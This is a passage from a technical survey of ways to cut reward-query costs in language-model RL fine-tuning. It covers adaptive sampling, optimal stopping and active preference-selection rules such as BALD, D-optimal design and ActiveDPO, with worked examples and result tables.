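where a and b are small positive constants. With a and b both 1, eight wrong answers give an estimate of 10%. Suppose the discount is one half and one of the next eight answers is right. The counts become 1 correct out of 12, and the estimate rises to 14%. Because it never reaches zero, a run of bad luck can't exclude a prompt for good. This version splits the weight, drawing samples in proportion to 1/√p̂ and multiplying the gradient by about 1/√p.

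The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Accuracy is the average over four sets of test problems, weighted by size.

| Method | Answers generated per prompt | Answers trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 4 | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 8 | 8 | 46.1% |
| Reinforce-Ada-Est | about 8 | about 8 | 46.5% |
| Reinforce-Ada-Seq, balanced | about 8 to 10 | 4 | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 16 | 16 | 47.3% |

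With roughly the same amount of sampling, Reinforce-Ada-Est beat GRPO by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, and the balanced version beat GRPO by 1.5. The balanced version also matched GRPO with 16 answers while using less generation, fewer oracle queries and less gradient computation. Its gain came from test sets other than the hardest one, a collection of recent competition problems, where it scored 17.5%, compared with 17.9% for GRPO with 16 answers and 18.5% for Reinforce-Ada-Est.

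On three other models, the balanced version beat GRPO by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but GRPO used only four answers per prompt in those tests. The extra sampling also made updates slower. Each update took 290 seconds with the balanced version and 102 seconds with four-answer GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 375 and 236 seconds on the 7-billion-parameter model.

Stopping after enough correct answers, without requiring wrong ones, gave only 46.1%. As the policy improves, most prompts reach that target in the first round, and the groups again contain mostly correct answers. The balanced version keeps sampling to find wrong answers, so the number of samples it drew fell at first and rose again after about 300 updates.

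### Predicting which prompts to skip

Developers often remove unsuitable prompts before training starts. Reinforce-Ada sampled 16 answers to each problem from the original model, then discarded problems with no correct answers or more than 37.5% correct. This takes 16 checks per problem, and a problem with a 5% pass rate still has a 44% chance of getting no correct answers and being discarded. The measured pass rates also become outdated as the policy improves.

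During training, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates and scores groups of answers for extra prompts, discarding any group with identical rewards, until the batch is full. This saves only gradient computation, because the discarded groups have already been generated and scored. In the Reinforce-Ada experiments, DAPO reached 45.9%, just above GRPO with four answers.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, choose prompts before generating any samples. Their method, MoPPS, keeps a probability distribution for each prompt's pass rate, based on its past results. At each step, it draws a random value from every candidate prompt's distribution and trains on the prompts whose values are closest to 50%. The random draw gives prompts with few past results a chance of being chosen. After eight wrong answers to a new prompt, for example,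 there is still a 1% chance of drawing a value above 40%.

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Answers generated and checked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.2% |
| Random prompts | 737,000 | 48.6% |
| DAPO's filter | 2,933,000 | 52.0% |
| MoPPS | 737,000 | 51.8% |

MoPPS nearly matched DAPO's filter with a quarter of the generation and a quarter of the oracle queries. The pattern was the same with a 7-billion-parameter model. Part of the lead over random prompts may reflect a weak baseline, since the random-prompt run's performance collapsed during training. Qu and colleagues also tried checking every prompt with the original model first. This pilot took about 60,000 extra answers, and the final average was slightly lower, at 51.7%.

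MoPPS mostly avoids hard prompts until training on other prompts has made them easier, which gives more mixed groups per query. Reinforce-Ada instead samples them more times right away, which makes more sense if the model can learn something from them that it can't learn from easier prompts.

A running count can't predict anything about a prompt the policy has never tried. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a model to predict from a new question how much the rewards in its group will vary. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses past results to model how each prompt moves between being unsolved, partly solved and solved as training continues. Both choose prompts before generating answers, so they too can save queries.

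### Stopping at a good enough candidate

When the aim is one good output, as in RAFT, a developer can stop as soon as one appears. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as the Pandora's box problem from economics. Opening a box costs c and reveals a random reward, and the player may keep the best reward found. If the distribution of rewards is known, the best strategy is to stop at the first reward above a threshold τ that satisfies

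E[max(0, r − τ)] = c

At this threshold, the expected improvement from one more sample equals the penalty for drawing it. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the penalty is 0.1σ, the threshold is 0.90σ above the mean. It takes 5.4 samples on average to exceed it, and the accepted output averages 1.45σ above the mean, slightly better than the best of eight samples does on average.

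In practice, the distribution of rewards differs between prompts, and the developer has to learn it while sampling. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold from the rewards so far and add a margin for uncertainty, so that sampling doesn't stop too soon. Their method matched best-of-K's reward with 15% to 35% fewer outputs, which saved both the generation and the reward query for each output avoided. They tested it on answering users' prompts rather than on training. The saving should carry over to RAFT, which needs only the best output, but GRPO also learns from the other outputs, and stopping early would leave it with fewer of them.

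Ordinary comparisons don't show whether both answers are bad. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) therefore let raters reject both, and set the reward scale so that acceptable answers score above zero. Their system generates answers in small batches and stops when one scores above zero. In a test that allowed up to 32 film reviews per prompt, this was 22% faster than generating all 32.

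With a stricter threshold, the same system could prevent mistakes. For 210 of 1,000 prompts, best-of-32 picked an unacceptable review that the reward model had approved, compared with 104 with a single candidate. Two batches of 16 with the stricter threshold reduced the number from 210 to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. This was a small test with a 270-million-parameter model and simulated raters.

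Sampling one output at a time uses the fewest queries but takes the longest, a serious problem with a slow oracle. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, allow at most two batches. After the first, their method compares the expected benefit of a second with its cost in samples and waiting time. If the best output so far beats a share u of the model's outputs, N more samples should raise that share by

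(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1))/(N+1)

For eight more samples, this is 10 percentage points if u is 80%, but only 0.9 if u is 95%. In simulations, the method reached best-of-K's reward with less sampling and delay combined.

### Scoring many answers and training on a few

The PODS method in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) reduces training computation rather than the number of reward queries. It generates and scores a large group of answers, called rollouts, but trains on only the subset whose rewards vary most. This subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring answers and some of the lowest. For right-or-wrong rewards, an equal number of right and wrong answers is best where the group allows it. Choosing two of the four summaries in the earlier example would give A and D, the same pair that best-against-worst DPO uses.

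PODS reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast in every setting tested. Modern hardware can easily generate many answers in parallel, but training on them takes much more memory. PODS saves only gradient computation, because the oracle has to score every answer before PODS can choose which ones to train on. In the tests on a single graphics processor, PODS needed scores for 32 or 64 answers per prompt, compared with 8 or 16 for ordinary GRPO. With a paid oracle, the extra scores would have made training more expensive.

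### When each score is expensive

The experiments with GVM-RAFT, Reinforce-Ada, MoPPS and PODS all used tasks with known answers, where a program can check thousands of outputs for almost nothing. A GVM-RAFT pilot with eight answers per prompt needs about 80,000 checks for every ten or so updates. At Lambert's prices, those checks would cost up to $800 with an AI judge and about $80,000 with human raters, not counting the samples used for training. Graded scores also have no natural pass rate, so a developer would have to choose what score counts as correct, and the allocation would depend on that choice.

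Judge errors also cause problems for methods that search for rare successes. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the true pass rate is 50%, 95% of accepted answers are right, but if it is 1%, only 17% are. Sampling until something passes would then use the most queries on the prompts where accepted answers are least reliable.

Using a model as a judge can increase training time and computation. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used a model with 117 billion parameters to judge each step of a search. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four for standard GRPO, an increase of 33% in time and 66% in GPU-hours.

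*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reduced the number of judge calls by checking correctness first. Its training rewarded correct answers and also used GPT-4o-mini to score whether the reasoning was faithful to the text. Only groups containing both correct and incorrect answers were sent to the judge. This halved the cost of judging, although three training runs still took about 100,000 calls. The method didn't reduce the number of answers generated, and it works only for tasks that have both a checkable answer and a quality that needs judging.

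## Rules for choosing which comparisons to ask about

With 16 candidates for a prompt, a selective method can choose from 120 pairs and may send only one, or none, to the oracle. Acquisition rules for making this choice vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what makes an answer worth a query.

### The selective loop

Most selective methods repeat the same five steps:

1. Draw a set of prompts and generate candidates for each.
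2. Predict how the oracle would judge each pair, using a surrogate reward model or the policy itself.
3. Score the pairs with the acquisition rule and choose a batch.
4. Send the batch to the oracle.
5. Train on the answers, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

DPO gives the policy an implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), so the policy can act as its own surrogate. Each update requires waiting for the oracle, so the experiments below use batches of 50 to 1,000 comparisons.

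### Noise and missing knowledge

Suppose the surrogate is an ensemble of three reward models, trained on the same comparisons from different random starting weights. For a prompt with candidates A, B, C and D, they predict these chances that A wins:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A against C | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| A against D | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

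A common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose mean prediction p has the highest entropy:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit each for AB and AC, and 0.29 bits for AD. The rule therefore ranks AB and AC equally, both above AD.

An answer about AC would change the ensemble much more. If the three models start out equally likely to be right and the oracle prefers A to C, Bayes' rule raises the probability of model 3 from 33% to 60% and lowers that of model 1 to 7%. The combined forecast that A beats C rises from 50% to 71%. If the oracle prefers A to B, nothing changes, because all three models gave that result the same probability.

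The uncertainty about AC is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it. The uncertainty about AB appears to be noise, because the models in the ensemble predict even odds. If they are right, more data wouldn't make the outcome predictable. Human raters produce this kind of noise when two answers are about equally good.

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) subtracts the noise from the total:

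H(mean of the predictions) − mean of H(each prediction)

This rule scores AB at 0, AC at 0.35 bits and AD at 0, so it picks AC. A rule that picks the pair with the largest mean gap in reward chooses AD instead, because a 95% chance of winning means a gap of 2.94 under the Bradley–Terry formula, while the mean gap is zero for the other two pairs.

Disagreement only estimates the uncertainty due to limited training data, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. All three may predict 50% for AB because their training data contained nothing like it. Disagreement would then be low even though an answer would be very informative. All three may also be wrong about AD, and neither entropy nor disagreement would ever select that pair for the oracle.

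### Looking for confident mistakes

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, choose pairs with large gaps in the hope that the policy has some of them the wrong way round. Their method has two stages. The first estimates how varied the policy's answers to a prompt are, from N = 8 samples:

H(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log π(yₙ|x)

The prompts with the highest entropy go on to the second stage, where the policy generates two answers to each. The method then sends the oracle the 128 pairs with the largest implicit reward margin:

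|r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|

Prompt entropy differs from the entropy of a predicted choice. A request for a poem has high prompt entropy even if the policy can predict perfectly which of two poems a reader will like. Prompt entropy also sums log-probabilities over tokens, so prompts with long answers tend to score higher.

The reason for preferring large margins comes from DPO's update, which multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(r̂(loser) − r̂(winner)). With a margin of 3, this weight is 0.95 if the policy had the order wrong and 0.05 if it had it right. A tied pair always gets 0.5. Confident mistakes therefore change the policy most, but the developer can't tell them from confident correct predictions before asking. If the predictions the policy makes with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, their average weight is only 0.09. Large-margin pairs get a higher average weight than ties only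 when the oracle contradicts the policy more than half the time.

Muldrew and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. GPT-2 with 774 million parameters wrote positive completions of film reviews, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 was the oracle. After each batch, they retrained the original model on all of GPT-4's answers so far. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, against the untrained model for reviews and against human summaries for posts.

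| Task | Comparisons | Random pairs | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

The standard errors are at most 1.2 points. On reviews, the two-stage method did slightly better with 512 comparisons than random choice did with 768, about a third fewer. With 128 comparisons, no rule had a clear advantage. When the first batch is chosen, the policy is still identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and the choice is effectively random.

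Choosing prompts by entropy alone was hardly better than choosing at random, and adding entropy to the margin didn't help consistently. To choose 128 pairs of summaries, the entropy stage sampled 8 answers to each of 8,192 prompts, or 65,536 outputs, and the margin stage sampled another 4,096. Random choice needs only 256. At a tenth of a cent per output, sampling would cost about $70 for the two-stage method and about $4 for the margin alone, compared with $128 for the human comparisons themselves. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

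The margin rule may work less well as training goes on. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that Muldrew's method, one of their baselines, did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that as the implicit reward becomes more accurate, the policy already ranks most large-margin pairs correctly. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a similar two-stage rule against random choice on more recent models.

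### Ensembles and Thompson sampling

Several other rules need an estimate of uncertainty for each answer. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, get it from a group of small networks that all read the output of the same frozen language model. For each answer y, the mean of their scores is r(y) and the standard deviation is s(y). These give an upper and a lower bound:

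u(y) = r(y) + c · s(y),  l(y) = r(y) − c · s(y)

The constant c sets how wide the bounds are. The highest plausible chance that y beats y′ is σ(u(y) − l(y′)), and the lowest is σ(l(y) − u(y′)).

A rule called InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range between the two. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) similarly proposes a rule that uses the reward's confidence interval to decide which prompts to ask about.

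Double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that might be the best. It draws two reward functions at random from those that fit the data, takes the highest-scoring answer under each, and asks the oracle to compare the two answers. With an ensemble of reward models, drawing a function can mean picking one of the models at random.

In the example, if A's reward is set to zero in every model, B's is also zero, D's is −2.94, and C's is 2.20 in model 1, zero in model 2 and −2.20 in model 3. C is the best answer in model 1, while A and B tie for best in model 3. D is never best, so double Thompson sampling never selects it for a comparison. Avoiding bad answers is sensible for finding the best one with few queries, but DPO learns from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one.

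### The largest plausible quality gap

Melikidze and colleagues therefore propose two rules that choose contrasting answers. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the best answer under one random draw with the worst under the other. In the example, D is worst in all three models, so every query compares D with A, B or C.

DeltaUCB makes no random draws. It picks the pair with the largest value of

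σ(u(y) − l(y′))

which is the pair that could plausibly have the biggest difference in quality. Among the three pairs that include A, this value is 50% for AB, 86% for AC and 95% for AD when c = 1, so the rule picks AD. With c = 2, the value for AC rises to 97% and the rule picks AC. A larger c therefore moves the rule from known gaps toward possible ones. With all six pairs available, it would pick C and D at either setting, because C might be very good and D is reliably poor.

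DRTS and DeltaUCB are both based on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either one is. Their queries are useful when the surrogate is right, because the label then confirms a clear example of better and worse, whereas a largest-margin query in Muldrew's method is useful when the surrogate is wrong. With an AI judge as the oracle, DPO on pairs from either DRTS or DeltaUCB improved average benchmark scores more than twice as much as DPO on random pairs.

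If the surrogate can already predict the answer, the developer may learn very little from the label. Asking can still be useful because the surrogate's predictions can be wrong, especially early on, and the answers also improve the surrogate.

DeltaUCB and InfoMax also have a technical weakness. Adding the same constant to all of a model's Bradley–Terry scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change the standard deviations that these methods use. If the scores in the example are shifted so that C is zero in every model, instead of A, the standard deviations of A and B each become 1.79. At c = 1, the highest plausible chance that A beats B then rises from 50% to 97%, although all three models still predict 50%. Using the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores would avoid this problem. How much the problem matters in practice depends on how far apart the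 networks' scores drift in training.

### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Statisticians have long used a different approach, calculating how much each experiment would narrow down the unknown parameters. The calculation is simplest when the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and answer, and θ contains the weights to be learned. In a neural reward model, the features can be the inputs to the last layer.

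A comparison depends only on the difference in features, z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). If p is the predicted chance that y₁ wins, the Fisher information in a set of comparisons is the matrix

I = Σ p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

Its inverse approximates the variance and covariance of the estimated weights. D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that make the determinant of I as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

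1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀ I⁻¹ z

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when either sample is equally likely to win and about 0.05 when one has a 95% chance, so it gives less weight to comparisons with predictable answers. The other factor is large when past comparisons reveal little about the direction z. If the developer asks about the same pair many times, that factor shrinks toward zero even if p stays at 50%. The rule therefore stops selecting an evenly matched pair once it has enough data, without needing an ensemble.

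Suppose answers have two features, length and politeness. Past comparisons mostly concerned length, so the matrix I has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its determinant is 10.

| Next pair | Difference in length | Difference in politeness | Predicted result | New determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 50% | 10.25 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 95% | 11.9 |

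Uncertainty sampling ranks the first two pairs equally. D-optimal design picks the second because that pair differs in politeness, and the data so far leave the value of politeness much less certain. The third pair differs twice as much in politeness, but its result is so predictable that asking about it would be less informative.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight rules, including BatchBALD, a version of BALD for choosing whole batches. They used answers from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B to prompts from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, with public reward models simulating the labeller. In each round, a rule chose 125 to 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 possible ones. Two D-optimal rules, one of which accounted for past comparisons, needed fewer labels than the others, and their results varied less over five runs. Smaller batches also helped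 these two rules, since the model could learn from each batch before the rule chose the next. Retraining the small reward network on 10,000 comparisons took only a few minutes.

These experiments tested how well a reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt and which one it picked as the best, but didn't fine-tune a policy. Comparing answers to different prompts made every rule more efficient, and uncertainty sampling improved the most. But raters may find such comparisons harder, which a simulated oracle can't test.

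Finding the best batch would require checking an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues instead give every possible comparison a weight of 1, calculate how fast the determinant would change with each weight, and choose the comparisons with the largest effect on it. Two nearly identical comparisons have nearly the same effect, so this shortcut can select both, although the second adds little once the oracle has answered the first.

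*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to DPO by treating its objective as linear in the last layer of the policy. The method can collect new comparisons during training or pick the most informative part of an existing dataset. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues) extends optimal design from pairs to longer lists of answers.

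All of these methods depend on good features. For example, if the last layer doesn't represent tact, two answers that differ only in tact have z = 0, and the rule assigns no value to comparing them.

### Choosing by gradient

Lin and colleagues avoid relying on the last layer alone. ActiveDPO describes each pair by how the implicit reward would respond to changes in the policy's own weights:

g = ∇r̂(x, y₁) − ∇r̂(x, y₂)

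The rule picks the pair with the largest √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs already chosen, similar to the information matrix I in D-optimal design. But unlike I, V has no factor of p(1 − p), so the rule doesn't give less weight to pairs whose results are predictable.

To avoid filling a batch with near-duplicates, ActiveDPO updates V after choosing each pair. It can do this before the oracle answers because V doesn't depend on the answers. Suppose V starts as the identity matrix and a pair's gradient g has length 1, so the pair scores 1. Once that pair is in the batch, an identical pair scores only 0.71, while a pair whose gradient is orthogonal to g still scores 1.

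A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so Lin and colleagues calculate gradients only for a small set of LoRA weights and compress each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also scale every gradient to the same norm, because otherwise an answer's length would affect its chance of selection.

The ActiveDPO experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. Each iteration selected 50 of 3,000 pairs, which a reward model trained on human choices then labelled. ActiveDPO generally produced policies with higher average rewards than random choice, Muldrew's rule or APO, which picks the pair with the widest confidence interval under a linear reward. On summaries with Llama-2, however, the methods' reward curves ended close together. The same reward model also graded the policies, on 100 prompts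 per task.

Selection requires a gradient for each of 3,000 answers in every iteration. Training on the 50 chosen pairs for four epochs processes only 400 answers, so choosing the pairs takes more than seven times as many gradient calculations as training on them. Muldrew's margin requires the probabilities of the same answers but no gradients. With human raters, the computation for either method probably costs little compared with the labels, but that might not be true with a cheap AI judge.

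An experiment by Lin and colleagues supports using the policy itself to choose comparisons. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data and then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Comparisons selected for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### Asking only about uncertain pairs

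A developer can also go through the pairs one by one and decide whether each needs a label from the oracle. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, call their version of this ADPO. It calculates the implicit reward margin for each pair and compares it with a threshold Γ:

- If the margin is below Γ, it asks the oracle.
- If the margin is Γ or more, it uses the policy's own prediction as the label, known as a pseudo-label.

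The paper's formula prints the inequality the other way round, but in its results a higher threshold leads to more queries. Training uses both kinds of label. At Γ = 1.5, the main result's setting, the policy labels a pair itself only if it is at least 82% confident. In the example, the ensemble's average prediction would send AB and AC to the oracle and give AD the pseudo-label "A is better".

Ji and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, on a public dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. They used the dataset's labels as the oracle's answers. The last column shows the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

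| Training | Labels queried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels, best setting | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO scored 0.35 points higher than full DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had made 96% of its gain after 35,700 labels, so most of the saving was possible without choosing which comparisons to label. ADPO's lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where it scored 45.5 and full DPO scored 41.9. On the other five benchmarks together, ADPO did slightly worse. The paper doesn't report repeated runs.

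Skipping the confident pairs without labelling them did no better than stopping DPO early, even with more queries. The improvement therefore came from the pseudo-labels, which contain no new information from the oracle and push the policy further in the direction it already favours. They can push it too far, as at Γ = 1.0, where ADPO used only 16,000 labels but its score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 27.9 before training to 20.4.

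### How many comparisons are enough

Ji and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of queries, for a more theoretical algorithm called APPO. In each round, it receives a prompt and picks two answers. It asks the oracle only if √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z) is above a threshold Γ, where Σ adds up z zᵀ over past queries. This is the same measure of missing data that appears in D-optimal design. The number of queries is at most of order

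d²/Δ²

leaving out logarithms and constants. Here d is the number of features, and Δ is the smallest non-zero difference in reward between the best answer to a prompt and any other answer, across all prompts.

In the proof, each query above the threshold Γ adds information in a direction that still lacks it, which can happen only about d/Γ² times in d dimensions. The error in a predicted difference is about √d times the measure above, so Γ must be about Δ/√d for the algorithm to tell the best answer from the next best. Substituting this for Γ gives a limit of about d²/Δ² queries. The limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so it is the same for a million prompts as for 100,000.

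The result requires several assumptions:

- The reward is a linear function of known features, and both the features and the weights are bounded.
- The oracle chooses between answers with a probability that depends on the difference in their rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and that probability always responds at least a little to a change in the difference.
- Δ is greater than zero, and the developer knows it or finds a suitable value by trial and error.

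A language model can produce a huge number of answers, and many are almost as good as the best, so Δ may be tiny. With 100 features and a Δ of 0.1, d²/Δ² is a million. Ji and colleagues say that the proof doesn't cover ADPO, the practical method. APPO requests a comparison when it has too little data about a pair, while ADPO requests one when the predicted difference is small, which could equally well be due to noise.

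Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a different goal, which is to predict the better answer in every pair of a fixed collection. For this, they argue, D-optimal design looks at the wrong thing. If the estimated reward difference for a pair is 3 and the uncertainty is ±2, the order is already clear. If the estimate is 0.1 ± 0.5, it isn't, although the interval is much narrower. Their greedy rule therefore picks the pair with the largest

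D(z) − |θ̂ᵀz|

where θ̂ᵀz is the estimated difference and D(z) is half the width of its confidence interval. The scores here are −1 and 0.4, so the rule picks the second pair.

In one case, the greedy rule's benefit can be calculated up to constants and logarithms. There are d pairs, each depending on a different feature. All but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. A rule that always picks the widest interval spreads its queries almost evenly, so it keeps querying the easy pairs until it has resolved the hard one. It needs about d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels compared with 200.

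Zhao and Jun's more general result concerns a second algorithm, which plans its queries in rounds. The leading term in its label count is proportional to

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of (zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z) / (θ*ᵀz)²

where λ is the share of queries given to each pair, H(λ) is the Fisher information per query, and θ* contains the true weights. For the best possible λ, ρ* finds the pair with the most uncertainty relative to its true difference. Earlier guarantees covered the worst case, while this one is lower for collections of pairs that are easy to tell apart. They also prove that any method that meets the same standard of reliability on all such problems needs a number of labels close to ρ*, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on how one-sided the comparisons are. If no answer has more than a 95% chance of winning, that factor is about 2.6.

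The full bound has other terms that can be much larger. The algorithm starts with a warm-up phase whose length grows with d². Zhao and Jun used 75 warm-up labels in a synthetic test with 100 pairs and 15 features, but the formula would require more than six million for a 5% chance of failure.

They tested the greedy rule on a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, with features from a frozen Gemma 2 model and batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, its predictions of held-back choices were more accurate than those of random choice and four other rules. D-optimal design improved quickly at first and then slowed, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. When the resulting reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the greedy rule's picks again scored highest on average under two larger reward models, but some differences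 were within the margin of error. Like Shen and colleagues, they didn't train a policy on the results.

Trying to order every pair correctly also requires many ratings for near-ties. If two samples differ by 1 in reward, raters choose the better one 73% of the time, and about 18 ratings are usually enough to identify it with 95% confidence. If they differ by 0.1, raters choose the better one 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 ratings. A policy that learned the wrong order for the second pair would lose only 0.1 reward on that prompt.

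## Letting a learned reward model rank while the oracle is asked rarely

A reward model that predicts comparisons well can rank every candidate using very little compute, as well as choose questions for the oracle. The expensive oracle then only has to answer the questions that improve the reward model. This lets the developer train on the best and worst of 16 outputs, as ranking methods do, while asking the oracle for at most one comparison per prompt.

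### One round, step by step

Google DeepMind tested this combination on Gemma 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a loop that handles prompts in batches of 64:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Use an ensemble of 100 reward models to predict the chance that each answer beats each of the others.
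3. For each prompt, send the oracle the pair whose predicted chance varies most across the ensemble.
4. Update the reward models on the 64 new choices.
5. Rank the 16 answers with the updated reward model. Train the policy on the queried pair, and on the highest-ranked answer against the lowest.
6. Sample 16 answers to each of 64 more prompts. Train the policy on the best against the worst and the second best against the second worst, without asking the oracle.

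The 100 reward models share one large network, a copy of Gemma, and differ only in the small networks attached to its output, which add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each model in this ensemble adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the oracle's choices. On answers like those already labelled, the trained network learns to offset the random one, so the models agree. On unfamiliar answers, the differences between the random networks remain, so the models' predictions differ. Another small network, outside the ensemble, scores answers for ranking.

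In the earlier example with three reward models, the variance is 0.107 for A against C and zero for the other two pairs, so this rule picks A and C, as BALD does. The rule also avoids DeltaUCB's weakness because it compares win probabilities instead of raw scores.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a remark about water-rich vegetables is positive or negative. The ensemble's variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and highest for "positive" and "Neutral." They chose these pairs before training the ensemble, so its disagreement could only reflect how differently the shared network represented the two answers.

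### The constant that prevents collapse

For each pair, the policy update changes the log-probability of answer y in proportion to

p(y beats y′) − 1/2 + ε

where p comes from the reward model and ε is a small positive constant, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Training uses every pair in both orders. If the best answer has an 80% chance of beating the worst, the two signals without the nudge are +0.3 and −0.3. With ε = 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25. A second term penalises the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent weights.

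Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while, then its win rate collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works. One likely reason is that training a sampled answer to be less likely doesn't control where the lost probability goes, so some can end up on bad outputs that nobody has sampled. The nudge adds a net push toward answers the policy already gives.

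### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The experiment used 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to creative writing. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human choices, served as the simulated oracle. It drew each choice at random with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Asghari and colleagues compared four training methods:

| Method | Source of the answers judged | Pair sent to the oracle | Pairs that train the policy |
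|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | starting model | random | random, no nudge |
| Periodic | policy retrained every 25,600 labels | random | random, no nudge |
| Online | policy updated every 64 labels | random two of 16 | queried pair and top against bottom, with nudge |
| Online with selection | policy updated every 64 labels | highest variance among 16 | queried pair and top against bottom, with nudge |

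Online training with selection matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. At Lambert's price of about $1 per human comparison, that would save about $180,000. Each label required generating up to 32 answers, so 20,000 labels would require up to 640,000 answers, which would cost up to $640 at a tenth of a cent each.

The online method with random pairs is the control for selection, since it differs from the last method almost only in how it chooses pairs. The last method won more often with the same number of labels. Online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training. But Asghari and colleagues show these differences only as curves and don't say how many labels each step saved, so the tenfold figure can't be credited to selection alone.

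Fresh answers explain only part of the gain from offline to online training, because the online methods also ranked 16 answers to find training pairs and used the nudge. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the oracle's choices, without a reward model, it did somewhat better than with offline training but clearly worse than with the online method that used a reward model.

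The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. The curves predict that selective training on a million labels would match offline training on a billion. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so this extends the offline curve about 5,000 times beyond the data.

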